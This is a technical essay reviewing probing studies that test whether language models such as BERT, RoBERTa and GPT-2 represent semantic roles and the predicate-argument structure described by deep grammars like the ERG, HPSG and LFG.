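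In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) finds the case for language models as accounts of human cognition weak at all three of the vision scientist David Marr's levels. These are the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and its physical machinery. Futrell and Mahowald report that he also mentions sharks, which find prey by sensing electricity, and dolphins, which use echolocation. They answer that dolphin scientists would still learn a great deal from a shark.

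That answers Resnik, but it doesn't justify using a grammar as a reference. Nobody would check a reading of a shark's brain against a description of echolocation, though a description of where the prey is would suit both animals. Predicate-argument structure is more like the prey's location, because anyone who understands "Kim tried to leave" has to work out who tried and who would leave. The argument from hard problems therefore supports looking for these roles more than looking for the steps by which a particular grammar derives them.

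Futrell and Mahowald don't expect a neat match. They regard linguistic structure as a "real pattern", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for an abstraction that makes behaviour simpler to describe and predict, even if the underlying mechanism is messy. They cite a study by Papadimitriou and colleagues, which found that BERT represented being a subject as a matter of degree, with subjects of passive and intransitive verbs less subject-like than subjects of active transitive ones. A reference that includes roles might explain part of this. A passive subject usually has the role the object would have in the active sentence, so a measure that mixes grammatical function with role would rank it lower. But that wouldn't explain the result for intransitive subjects, which usually have the first role in the ERG.

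If any rough fit is accepted as a real pattern, no result could count as evidence against the grammar. The best reply is again to require that roles predict something about the model that subjects and objects do not.

Graded behaviour alone is not evidence against a grammar. McCoy describes a supporting experiment in a commentary printed with Futrell and Mahowald (2026), *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, the journal version of the article. He and his colleagues trained a network on many artificial languages until it had the biases of a formal theory of syllables. It then learned new syllable patterns from 100 examples, while standard networks needed 20,000. The network could also learn languages that the theory ruled out completely, but it needed far more data. Its behaviour was therefore graded, even though the researchers had trained it to follow a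 theory with sharp boundaries.

### Four explanations for the same result

Suppose a researcher uses a probe to predict the filler of each role and compares the predictions with the ERG's analysis. At least four explanations can each account for either a match or a mismatch.

| Explanation | How it can produce a match | How it can produce a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the structure | The probe reads it correctly | The probe is too weak, or looks at the wrong layer or word |
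| The probe supplied the structure | The probe learned to work out roles from vocabulary and word order | What the probe learned fails on new sentences |
| The grammar is wrong | The probe learned the grammar's mistake in training | The probe is right |
| The model gets the same result another way | The roles are there at the end, but the model didn't reach them by the grammar's steps | The model uses roles correctly but doesn't store them in a form the probe can read |

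Futrell and Mahowald consider an idealised case involving c-command, a relation between positions in a phrase tree. In this case, a neuron's value is positive for a pair of words if and only if the first c-commands the second. They would conclude that the relation is useful for processing English and that a system can learn it with little built-in knowledge of language. They think a failure to find the relation would be harder to interpret, because the method might have missed it, people might use it while models do without it, or neither might need it. They add that no real experiment would give such clear results.

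A particular worry is that a match may come from the probe rather than the model. In *Schrödinger's Tree*, Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) write that researchers usually take a high probe score to mean the model has learned a property, because the property can be decoded from its activations. This inference can fail because, as Futrell and Mahowald warn, an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there. Control tasks, which test how well a probe learns arbitrary labels, help to detect this. Kulmizev and Nivre also distinguish syntactic structure from the devices that express it. In "the dog chased the cat from the room", English marks the chaser by position, while Finnish would mark it by case. A probe that has learned to choose the noun before the verb will match the grammar on the English sentence without having found any syntactic structure.

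How much a match should change a researcher's mind depends on how likely it was without the structure. If $S$ means that the model has the structure and $M$ that the probe matches the grammar on a test set, then

$$\frac{P(S \mid M)}{P(\neg S \mid M)} = \frac{P(M \mid S)}{P(M \mid \neg S)} \cdot \frac{P(S)}{P(\neg S)}.$$

In a made-up example, the researcher starts out 50% confident that the model has the structure, and a match has a 95% probability if it does. On ordinary sentences, where word order nearly always gives the right answer, a match might have an 80% probability even if the model lacks the structure, so observing one would raise the researcher's confidence only to 54%. On sentences like those with "seemed" and "tried", where word order doesn't help, the 80% might drop to 10%, and a match would raise confidence to 90%.

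### The same roles from different derivations

HPSG, LFG and TAG all make Kim the one who tries and the one who leaves in "Kim tried to leave", but HPSG does so with a shared index, LFG with an equation between subjects and TAG with a link to a silent PRO. If $R(d)$ stands for the roles that follow from a derivation $d$, then

$$R(d_{\text{HPSG}}) = R(d_{\text{LFG}}) = R(d_{\text{TAG}}).$$

Finding these roles in a model cannot show which derivation the model followed, or whether it followed any of them, just as one can't tell from a sorted list how it was sorted. The same problem can arise within one framework. In "Kim quietly left on Monday", a grammar may attach either "quietly" or "on Monday" to the verb first, and the roles are the same either way.

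In her work as a grammar engineer, Butt has found that simplifying either the phrase structure rules or the feature system complicates the other. Where a grammar stores a fact is therefore partly the engineer's choice, and a model may well store it elsewhere. The three frameworks agree on who fills which role in the sentence about Kim, but their full analyses are not interchangeable. Kulmizev and Nivre note that converting an analysis from one framework to another usually relies on rough rules and loses information.

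In another commentary on the article, Millière thinks researchers can go beyond comparing end results. He treats a grammar as a hypothesis about an algorithm, and would test it with causal interventions that copy activations between sentences, to see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Such a test might distinguish some of the derivations. In HPSG and LFG, a single item fills both of Kim's roles, so replacing it should change both who tries and who leaves. In TAG, the two positions could in principle be changed separately. If a researcher changed who tries without changing who leaves, a single shared item would be a poor description of the model. This result still wouldn't confirm TAG, because a network could have copied the information about Kim to two places.

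One objection is that a sufficiently contrived mapping can make any network appear to implement any algorithm. Millière replies that researchers can allow only simple mappings and require them to predict the effects of new interventions. A harder objection to answer is that an HPSG grammar is not an algorithm. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), a study that uses the ERG to compare texts by people and models, describes the grammar's types as sets of constraints that make a construction possible. Merging these sets in any order gives the same result. Predicting intermediate steps also requires a parser, and two parsers can take different steps with the same grammar. Millière's test would therefore apply to a grammar together with a parser.

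A precedent from the 1960s is discouraging. Psycholinguists expected a sentence to be harder to process the more transformations (steps that turn one structure into another) its analysis contained. Müller considers this idea disproven. Nair and Phillips, in their commentary, call it a widely cited cautionary tale, though they think some of the findings about which constructions are harder have lasted.

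### Complete sentences and unfinished ones

The ERG maps sentences to complete structures, as Zamaraeva and colleagues put it, whereas a model that reads from left to right processes each word without access to the words that follow. In "Kim started the car", Kim is a semantic argument of "started". In "Kim started to cough", "started" is a raising verb and Kim is a semantic argument only of "cough". The model's activation at "started" is the same in both sentences because the words up to that point are the same. A probe that uses only that activation will therefore be wrong about one of them, however good the model is.

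"Tried" causes less trouble. Kim is the one trying whether the sentence continues with "the soup" or "to leave", so the model could record that role immediately. To avoid the problem, researchers could therefore use the grammar's full analysis only for roles that the words so far already settle. They could also read the activations later in the sentence, but they would then have to find where the model stores the information about Kim.

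A third possibility is to turn the reference itself into a prediction. For a role $r$ and the first $k$ words of a sentence, the appropriate target is

$$P(r \mid w_{1:k}) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid w_{1:k}) \sum_{d \in D(s),\; r \in d} p(d \mid s),$$

where $s$ runs over the complete sentences that begin with those words and $D(s)$ contains the analyses of $s$. The ERG's ranking model provides $p(d \mid s)$, but the grammar contains nothing about how likely each continuation is. A researcher could sample continuations from the language model and parse them with the ERG. If 70% of the continuations of "Kim started" made it a raising verb, a probe at "started" should give Kim a role in the starting with a probability of about 30%. The target would then depend partly on the model under study, which is reasonable for testing whether its activations fit its own predictions but would hide any mistake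 in those predictions.

### Goals, beliefs and plans

Much interpretability research is about what a model is trying to do, what it takes to be true or what it will do next, and a grammar does not describe any of these. If a chatbot writes "I want to help you", the ERG can identify the speaker as the one who wants and the one who helps. It would give the same analysis if a novelist had written the sentence for a liar, so the analysis cannot show whether the model has that goal.

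Beliefs may be harder still. Futrell and Mahowald repeat Dennett's observation that we believe things we have never thought, such as that the moon is not made of cheese. There may be no single state in the head that corresponds to such a belief, and there is no sentence to parse. They also suggest that simple next-word predictors may have no goals, but that an AI agent may need them for some tasks, such as helping a user write code that runs.

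A grammar can still partly check some of these readings. The sentence "Kim believes that Lee left" reports Kim's belief and leaves open whether Lee really left. If a probe for the model's own beliefs responds equally to this sentence and to "Lee left", it may be detecting the mention of an event rather than a belief that it happened. A grammar can also be used to test an interpretation method. If the method cannot recover who tried and who left, which a researcher can look up in the grammar's analysis, there is little reason to trust it on a model's goals, which cannot be looked up. Success on this test would be weaker evidence about how the method performs on goals, because the words of a sentence usually express who did what, while a model may never put its goals into words.

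## Probes that look for predicate-argument structure

In 2020, Wu and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far between a deep grammar's output and a language model's activations. They trained a linear parser to rebuild complete DM graphs, the reduced form of the ERG's analyses, from RoBERTa's frozen activations. Others had tested isolated DM arcs, but as far as Wu and colleagues knew, nobody had tried to extract the whole graph.

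To find out whether roles are as easy to extract as syntax, they trained the same kind of probe on syntactic trees. The trees follow Stanford Dependencies, a forerunner of UD, and come from the same *Wall Street Journal* corpus as the DM graphs. The training sets are similar in size, with 39,832 sentences for syntax and 33,964 for DM. For every pair of words, the parser scores how likely an arc is and which label it should have. The ceiling for each task is the score of the stronger parser, whose training also adjusts RoBERTa's weights.

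The table gives the share of words with the right head and label for syntax, and labelled F1 on the arcs for DM.

| | Probe | Ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax, RoBERTa-base | 81.7 | 95.2 | 13.5 |
| DM, RoBERTa-base | 70.7 | 94.2 | 23.5 |
| Syntax, RoBERTa-large | 77.7 | 95.3 | 17.6 |
| DM, RoBERTa-large | 67.7 | 94.4 | 26.7 |

The contrast is starker for whole sentences. With RoBERTa-base, the probe gets every arc and label right in 13.9% of the syntactic trees but only 3.1% of the DM graphs, while the ceiling parser does so for about half of each. BERT-base shows the same pattern. Wu and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes syntax easy to extract but not semantics.

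A probe with an F1 of 70.7 still gets roughly seven arcs in ten right, so a good deal of the structure is accessible. The ceiling doesn't show that the rest was already in the pretrained model, because training on 34,000 annotated sentences could have put it there.

### Why DM may be harder for a linear probe

The gap might also reflect the task rather than the model. The DM annotation can't be much noisier than the syntactic annotation, because the ceiling parser scores almost as well on it (94.2 against 95.2). But DM has several other difficulties that a powerful parser can overcome and a linear probe can't.

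For syntax, the software searches for the best-scoring complete tree, in which every word has exactly one head. An arc with an uncertain score can therefore come out right because the alternatives would break the tree. DM graphs need not be trees, so the software accepts or rejects each arc separately. In "Kim tried to leave", the syntactic probe has to assign "Kim" one head. The DM probe has to mark "Kim" as an argument of both verbs and leave "to" without arcs. It also has more labels to assign, 59 compared with the 42 that *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) counts in Stanford-type trees for the same newspaper corpus.

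DM arcs may also be longer than syntactic ones. In "A similar technique is almost impossible to apply to other crops", DM links "apply" directly to "technique", five words earlier, while the syntactic tree connects them through other words. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that structural probes perform worse when the related words are further apart and when the relation is deeper in the tree, but that the predictability of the words makes no difference. The paper tested syntactic arcs, but semantic arcs probably have the same problem.

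The model may also store the structure in a form that no linear map can read. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) found that a probe using a radial basis function, a nonlinear measure of how close two vectors are, recovers BERT's syntactic trees better than a linear one. Linear probes therefore seem to understate even how much syntax the model stores. But a more flexible probe can also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model.

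RoBERTa-large has nearly three times as many parameters as RoBERTa-base and a slightly higher ceiling on both tasks, yet the probe does worse on it for both syntax and roles. The larger model probably encodes grammar in a way that is harder to read linearly, rather than encoding less of it. If so, a low score on DM might have the same cause.

Wu and colleagues' scores are totals over all arcs. A fairer comparison would report separate scores for arcs that the two schemes share and arcs that only DM has, and use the same method to assemble the answer for both tasks. In "Kim tried to leave", both schemes link Kim to "tried", but only DM links Kim to "leave". If a probe found the shared arcs equally well in both tasks but missed the arcs that only DM has, that would be good evidence that the model makes syntax more accessible than roles.

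They do offer some independent support for their conclusion. They had a parser produce the DM graph of each input sentence, and added a network to RoBERTa that passes information between words along the graph's arcs. The combination consistently beat RoBERTa alone on GLUE, a collection of tasks such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and the advantage grew when there was less training data. Versions without the full labelled graph helped less. Even a version that used the graphs only in training, and needed no more computation than RoBERTa afterwards, improved the results. If RoBERTa had already represented roles in a form these tasks could easily use, the graphs should have added little.

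No one appears to have published a repeat of the DM probe on a current model. RoBERTa is from 2019, reads text in both directions and has at most 355 million parameters, so the figure of 70.7 is best treated as a historical result. Newer studies have looked for roles in larger or more recent models, but with simpler labels.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe's score depends partly on what the model has learned and partly on what the probe works out during its own training. Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, measure the probe's contribution by replacing the real labels with random ones. For roles, a researcher could draw a rule at random for each verb, so that "leave" always takes the first word of the sentence as its argument, "try" always takes the last, and so on. No language model can have learned these rules. If a probe follows them on new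 sentences, it must have memorised them verb by verb. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{score on real labels} - \text{score on random labels}.$$

A probe that scores 85% on real roles and 80% on random ones may owe most of its accuracy to memorisation. This is much less likely if the scores are 85% and 30%. But a probe can still be highly selective if it relies on a shortcut that works for all verbs alike. For example, a probe that had learned only to choose the nearest noun before the verb would usually be right on the real labels, and the rule wouldn't help it predict the random ones.

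Running the same probe on an untrained model, whose weights are random, helps detect such shortcuts. The model has learned nothing from text, but its layers still carry information about the sentence's words and their positions. If the probe scores almost as well on this model as on the trained one, the words, their order and the probe's own training are enough to explain its score.

*A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) reports that, starting just after BERT's second layer, linear probes can distinguish four sentence patterns using the representation of any of the main words. The "way" construction, as in "She elbowed her way through the crowd", stands out most clearly. But every example of that construction contains the word "way", which even an untrained network could pass on to the probe. Showing that BERT represents the pattern rather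 than the word would require a probe that also rejects sentences like "She lost her way in the crowd".

### Untrained, frozen and fine-tuned models compared

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) included an untrained baseline. They trained four small left-to-right models on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, then tested them on QA-SRL, a dataset that expresses roles as questions, such as "Who took a walk?" for the sentence "The dog took a long walk in the park". The model reads the question and then the sentence, and two linear read-outs mark where the answer starts and ends. F1 measures how much the marked span overlaps with the correct answer, and each figure in the first three rows is the average of five runs.

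| Parameters, without word vectors | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Frozen pretrained model | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Fully fine-tuned model | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Gain from pretraining when word vectors are frozen too | −0.5 | +0.5 | +2.7 | +3.6 |

The frozen models beat the untrained ones by 12 to 19 points. However, only their layers were frozen. Training could still adjust the input vectors for individual words, as it could in the untrained models. Griffiths and Musolesi left these vectors adjustable because the marker between question and sentence had never been used that way in pretraining. In a stricter test, they froze everything except the marker and the read-outs, and the gain shrank to the values in the last row. Only the gains at the two larger sizes are statistically significant.

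They point out that word vectors alone can't identify roles, because "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog" contain the same words, so the layers must contribute. But training may have changed the vector for "who" so that the existing layers pick out a noun early in the sentence, which would be right in most ordinary sentences. The 12 to 19 points show that a little training can steer the layers towards roles. The 3 to 4 points in the strict test are better evidence that the layers already represented roles, though there is no such evidence at 0.4 million parameters. Griffiths and Musolesi reasonably reply that in a network with only two to four layers, a single adjustable marker may carry too little information for the task.

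To compare the models, they calculate how much of the possible improvement over the untrained model the frozen one achieves:

$$E = \frac{F_{\text{frozen}} - F_{\text{untrained}}}{F_{\text{fine-tuned}} - F_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

This share falls from 0.60 in the smallest model to 0.47 in the two largest. Pretraining helps the larger models more in absolute terms, but fine-tuning improves them even faster.

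Applying the same formula to the DM experiment would require scores from an untrained model, but the procedure that Wu and colleagues describe includes a ceiling and no untrained model. If an untrained RoBERTa scored, hypothetically, 60 on syntax and 33 on DM, the probe would achieve about 62% of the possible improvement on both, and the difference between syntax and semantics would vanish. If the untrained model scored below about 41 on syntax, though, the share for syntax would be higher whatever the score on DM. Their conclusion therefore depends on the untrained model's scores, which would be easy to obtain.

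#### Switching off the agent neurons

Griffiths and Musolesi also looked for individual neurons, single values inside a layer, that respond to a particular role. They used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation in each layer, kept the patterns that separated the roles, and selected up to 20 neurons that contributed most to them. Then they set the weights of these neurons to zero, fine-tuned the model, and measured F1 on questions about that role alone.

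Removing the "agent" neurons lowered F1 on agents by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smaller models but raised it by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger ones. Removing the "time" neurons lowered F1 on time expressions by 2.4 to 4.9 points at every size. Each figure comes from a single run, and the role-specific scores are low to begin with, so the 14.4-point increase needs confirmation.

There is stronger evidence that the agent neurons become less important in larger models. Griffiths and Musolesi repeated the test five times each on two established model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, without fine-tuning the models after removing the neurons. The removal lowered the score on agents by 9.4 points in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 0.8 in the 355-million one. In Pythia, the score fell by 8.3 points at 70 million parameters and by 1.5 at 160 million. At 410 million it rose by 0.5, which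 is well within the variation between runs. Removing random neurons changed the average score by at most 0.4 points.

They take this to mean that larger models spread the information about agents over more of the network. That is plausible, but part of the decline may come from removing twenty neurons from every model regardless of its size. Twenty neurons are about 4% of a layer in the smallest model and under 1% in the largest.

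It is also unclear what these neurons respond to. QA-SRL doesn't label its answers as agents or times, so Griffiths and Musolesi took the labels from an automatic role labeller built on BERT. In ordinary text most agents are subjects, so a neuron that responds to subjects could be mistaken for an agent neuron. Sentences like "Kim seemed to leave" would help to separate the two, because "Kim" is the subject of "seemed" but not its agent. QA-SRL doesn't capture this difference, since someone asked "Who seemed to leave?" would answer "Kim", just as they would for "Who tried to leave?"

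### When roles and sentence form conflict

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote 94 sentences in which either participant could perform the action, such as "The lawyer saved the author". They avoided ordinary text because readers can often infer the roles in it from plausibility. They compared each sentence with two variants, one that expresses the same roles in a different form ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and one that reverses the roles without changing the form ("The author saved the lawyer").

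They then measured how similar the activations for each pair of sentences were in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Persimmon with 8 billion. To represent a sentence, they used the activation at its final full stop, or in BERT at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. Before comparing the activations, they rescaled each value so that a few unusually large ones wouldn't dominate. In all four models, the sentence with reversed roles was closer to the original than the passive with the same roles was. About 120 people who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the passive to be closer.

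The comparison with people is a little uneven because a person judging how similar two sentences are will naturally think about meaning, while a model's activation contains everything it might need to predict words, including the form of the sentence. A model could represent roles well and still devote more of the vector to form. Denning and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to search for role information anywhere in the activations.

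This time they used 1,200 sentences in twelve forms, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". A linear classifier received the difference between two sentences' activations and decided whether the two had the same giver and receiver. They trained it on ten forms and tested it on the other two, for every possible choice of two, so it couldn't succeed by memorising particular forms. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, and guessing would give 50%. The best layer for which they give details, the fifth in GPT-2, averaged around 63%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which forms they left out. The accuracy of a probe that had found a general code for roles shouldn't vary so much.

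The classifier's task is awkward for a linear method, though. Suppose a direction in the activations has the value +1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. The difference between two sentences is then 0 if they have the same giver, and +2 or −2, depending on their order, if they have different givers. No single threshold separates 0 from both +2 and −2, so unless the pairs have a consistent order, the classifier could fail even when the activations clearly encode the giver. A probe trained to identify the giver in each sentence would avoid this problem.

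They had more success with attention heads, the components that determine how much information each word's vector takes from the others. They analyzed heads only in BERT, because the analysis requires a model whose words can attend in both directions. The same kind of classifier, given ten attention weights per sentence from the best of BERT's 144 heads, reached 79% on unseen sentence forms. Choosing the best of so many heads inflates this figure somewhat, but several others also did well. In the best head, the verb gave more weight to the agent than to the patient (the participant acted upon, here the receiver) in most sentence forms, regardless of where the two nouns stood.

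This contrast may explain why Wu and colleagues could recover most DM arcs while Denning and colleagues found so little in whole-sentence vectors. A role is a relation between two words. Attention heads and the DM parser both compare words in pairs, whereas a vector at the full stop would have to summarise all the roles in the sentence at once. Denning and colleagues repeated the first experiment with the average over all tokens, and in BERT with the verb's activation, and got similar results. But they tested only similarity in these repeats, so roles could still be readable from the activations of the verb and its arguments together.

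### The polar probe: adding labels to distance

The structural probe measures only how far apart two words are in a tree, so it gives the same result for "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat". *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) extends the probe so that, after its linear map, the length of the line between two words shows whether an arc connects them, and the line's direction shows the type of arc.

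For words $i$ and $j$ with activations $h_i$ and $h_j$, let $s_{ij} = h_i - h_j$. Training adjusts the matrix $B$ to fit the distances, as in the structural probe, and also to minimise

$$L_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s,\,s'} \bigl(\cos(Bs, Bs') - \mathbb{1}[\text{same label}]\bigr)^2,$$

where $s$ and $s'$ run over pairs of arcs, $N$ is the number of pairs, and the last term is 1 if both arcs have the same label and 0 otherwise. Two subject arcs should therefore point the same way, while a subject arc and an object arc should be at right angles. Averaging the training arcs with a given label yields a typical direction for it. The probe gives a new arc the label whose direction it fits best, and a line pointing the opposite way means that head and dependent have changed places.

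Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on UD trees of English web text. They checked how well the lines' directions separate arcs with the same label from arcs with different labels, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The polar probe scored 95%, the raw activations 80% and the structural probe 74%. The polar probe scored 50% on an untrained model, so it can't create these directions by itself. The 80% for raw activations suggests some of the success comes from parts of speech, because nouns and verbs occupy different regions and a subject arc usually connects the two.

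At each model's best layer, the probe found the right head and label for 70.2% of words in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama 2 and 60.6% in the similarly sized Mistral 7B. It only matched the structural probe at detecting whether an arc exists, so its improvement is in predicting the arcs' labels and direction.

These labels are syntactic. "Kim seemed to leave" and "Kim tried to leave" have the same UD labels, so the polar probe as published gives no information about who has which role. The obvious next step would be to train it on DM, but the geometry doesn't allow this, at least not exactly. Let $k$, $t$ and $l$ be the positions of "Kim", "tried" and "leave" after the linear map. In DM, Kim is ARG1 of both verbs. Both arcs should have length 1 and point in the same direction, which means that

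$$t - k = l - k, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad t = l.$$

The two verbs would have to be in the same place. But DM also has an ARG2 arc from "tried" to "leave", which should have length 1 and be at right angles to the others. No matrix can satisfy all three conditions, however well the model represents the sentence. "Kim seemed to leave" causes a milder conflict, because its two ARG1 arcs form a straight line and the squared distance from "seemed" to "Kim" becomes 4 instead of 2. Chains of identical labels cause the same conflict in UD.

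A trained probe would compromise, and a researcher might mistake the resulting errors on control verbs for a gap in the model's knowledge. A probe for DM therefore needs to score each label separately for every pair of words, as Wu and colleagues' parser does.

### A small part of a large literature

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles, published up to July 2025, on what language models know about syntax. Well-studied topics, such as agreement, word order and dependency structure, each have more than 50 articles. Topics on the border between syntax and meaning, such as pronoun reference, negation and ellipsis, have received much less attention. None of the review's eleven categories is specifically about semantic roles. The closest, "argument structure and constructions", also includes relative clauses.

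The review probably misses some work on roles, because its search terms combined language models with "syntactic structure" or "syntactic knowledge". Its list includes Wu and colleagues but not Denning and colleagues. Even so, the imbalance is clear, and it extends to models and languages. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results, and 69% of the articles test only English.

In the results the review can compare, models do worse on phenomena at the border between syntax and meaning. The review gathers published scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Median accuracy is above 85% for three kinds of agreement but below 75% for argument structure and for control and raising, with 50% expected from guessing. These scores measure behaviour, which can differ from what a probe finds.

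*Holmes*, by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, reports a similar difference from probes. They ran linear probes, checked with control tasks, on 59 models and 208 datasets, and found models stronger on word forms and syntax than on semantics, reasoning or discourse. By semantics they mean word meaning, so this is only indirect evidence about roles. They also probed only the last layer. In Llama 2, the polar probe worked best at layer 16 of 32, so a last-layer probe may well underestimate such models.

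Findings on model size also conflict. Waldis and colleagues found that larger models do better, particularly on word forms and syntax. RoBERTa-large did worse than RoBERTa-base on syntax and DM, and Denning and colleagues saw no improvement in roles from 110 million parameters to 8 billion. Because these studies differ in models, layers and labels, it is not yet clear whether roles become easier to read as models grow.

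Probing has become less common. Graichen and colleagues count 24 probing studies of models like BERT in 2022 and 9 in 2023, and hardly any of left-to-right models, which is probably why no one has followed up on the DM experiment. It could be repeated, since the annotated graphs still exist and many newer models have open weights. A repetition would mainly need to test every layer, include an untrained model and a control task, and score the arcs that only DM has separately from those it shares with a syntactic tree.

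## Whether the result depends on the grammar chosen

Wu and colleagues recovered syntactic trees much better than DM graphs from the same RoBERTa activations, so a researcher's estimate of how much structure the model contains would depend on which scheme they tried. That difference may be real, since syntax and semantic roles are different things. It would be more worrying if results also changed between two schemes that describe the same thing, because part of any match between model and grammar would then come from the choice of scheme. The ideal test would compare HPSG, LFG and TAG analyses of the same sentences, using one model. The closest studies compare simpler schemes.

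### Flat trees and tall trees

*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) compared UD with SUD (Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies), a variant that differs mainly in how it treats function words. In "The dog chased the cat from the room", UD links "chased" directly to "room" and attaches "from" to "room". SUD links "chased" to "from", and "from" to "room".

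They fitted two linear probes to each layer of multilingual BERT and of ELMo, an older kind of network. The first was a structural probe, and the second estimated each word's depth below the root. An algorithm combined the distances from the first probe and the depths from the second into a tree, and the score was the share of words with the right head.

Averaged over 13 languages, UD fitted better than SUD. In multilingual BERT, its lead reached 3 points at the seventh layer, and 4 points when the probe could combine all the layers. The lead was more than 10 points for Italian and Japanese at the best layers. SUD fitted somewhat better for Basque, and neither fitted clearly better for Finnish, Korean or Turkish.

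UD's lead may mean that BERT links content words directly, as UD does, or it may reflect UD's flatter trees. The first explanation would help anyone looking for roles, because schemes that link content words directly are closer in form to semantic graphs, as *Content Differences in Syntactic and Semantic Representations* (2019) points out. The difference in height is large, however. In the sentence about the dog, the longest path down from "chased" has two steps in UD and three in SUD, and the average height over the 13 treebanks is 4.20 for UD and 5.91 for SUD. SUD raises the height from 4.40 to 8.18 in Japanese, where UD had one of its largest leads, but only from 3.86 to 4.07 in Korean. Across languages, the added height and UD's lead have a correlation of 0.82.

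A tree's height can affect the score even if the model has no preference for either grammar. The depth probe must distinguish more levels in a taller tree, and the algorithm allows an arc only from a word with a smaller predicted depth to one with a larger predicted depth. If the probe gets that order wrong for two linked words, the algorithm can't draw the correct arc between them. The order is easier to predict in UD because function words are nearly always below the content word beside them, whereas in SUD a function word can come between two content words, as "from" does between "chased" and "room".

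Kulmizev and colleagues also trained full parsers on both schemes. The parsers found the right head for 89.9% of words in UD and 89.6% in SUD. They take this to rule out the explanation that SUD is harder to learn. The similar scores do make it unlikely that the SUD annotation is noisier, but a parser that can adjust BERT's weights may handle tall trees better than a linear probe can.

Since function words cause the extra height, we can't tell from the correlation whether the scores reflect a preference for direct links or a problem with tall trees. To test this, one could build an artificial scheme as tall as SUD but with arbitrary links between content words and function words. If it scored as badly as SUD, height would be the likely cause. If it scored much worse, BERT's activations would fit SUD better than SUD's score suggests.

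### Five labels or 189

For roles, the number of labels can cause a similar problem. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, probed multilingual BERT for three role schemes on the same sentences. PropBank numbers each verb's roles, with Arg0 usually the most agent-like. VerbNet has about 30 named roles, such as Agent and Instrument, which mean the same for every verb. FrameNet defines roles for each type of situation, so buying has a Buyer, a Seller and Money. The linear probe predicted the role from the vectors of a verb and one of its arguments.

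| | Labels, English | Accuracy, English | Labels, German | Accuracy, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 0.96 | 10 | 0.71 |
| VerbNet | 23 | 0.94 | 29 | 0.73 |
| FrameNet | 189 | 0.92 | 300 | 0.59 |

The English scores fall as the number of labels rises, which could pass for a preference for PropBank. But choosing among 189 labels is harder than choosing among five. Suppose, unrealistically, that all $K$ labels are equally common and that a probe with error rate $\varepsilon$ spreads its mistakes evenly. Its answers then carry

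$$I = \log_2 K - H(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \log_2 (K-1)$$

bits of information about the correct label, where $H(\varepsilon)$ is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right. That comes to about 2.0 bits for PropBank and 6.6 for FrameNet, so the scheme with the lowest accuracy yields the most information. Much of that information is about the verb, though. The label "Buyer" already implies that someone is buying something.

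A simpler explanation for the German FrameNet score is that the German corpus has only about 5,500 arguments for 300 labels, or 18 per label on average. The number of labels doesn't explain every difference, however, since German VerbNet has almost three times as many labels as German PropBank and a slightly higher score.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych were interested in which layers the probe used more than in its accuracy. The probe read a weighted average of all the layers, and in training it learned separate weights for the verb and the argument. For arguments, it relied on roughly the same layers as a probe for syntactic relations under all three schemes. For verbs, it relied on those layers again with English PropBank, but with VerbNet and FrameNet it shifted towards lower layers that hold information about the word itself.

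Kuznetsov and Gurevych conclude that the lower layers encode the sense of the verb. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean that BERT stores FrameNet roles and PropBank roles in different places. A probe can't predict the FrameNet role "Buyer" without information that the verb is about buying, so it has to use the layers where the verb's identity is easiest to extract.

German PropBank behaved like FrameNet, apparently because of how its labels were made. Annotators of the English PropBank tried to number roles consistently across similar verbs. The German numbers came from a semi-automatic conversion of FrameNet annotation and are consistent only within a type of situation. Two datasets called PropBank thus produced different results for the same model, so a study should report how its labels were made as well as the version of the scheme.

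### A direct comparison with LFG and HPSG

One paper, *Your Theory Is Wrong* (2024), directly compares a model's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to words, with the deep frameworks LFG, HPSG and categorial grammar. In categorial grammar, each word's category specifies what it combines with. The method builds one graph from the embeddings and another from a description of the framework in Backus-Naur form, then looks for where the two intersect. The paper concludes that the models match none of the frameworks fully and that they offer insights which "exceed traditional theories". Its abstract names no models and gives no scores, and the method raises several problems.

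Embeddings don't come with arcs. Someone has to decide when two vectors are close enough to count as connected, and this decision affects the overlap. If two graphs over the same $n$ words have $a$ and $b$ arcs placed at random, the expected number of shared arcs is

$$\frac{ab}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

With 100 words and 500 arcs in each graph, about 50 arcs would coincide by chance. A looser threshold that doubled the arcs in the embedding graph would double the chance overlap. An overlap therefore means little unless it is compared with the overlap for shuffled graphs.

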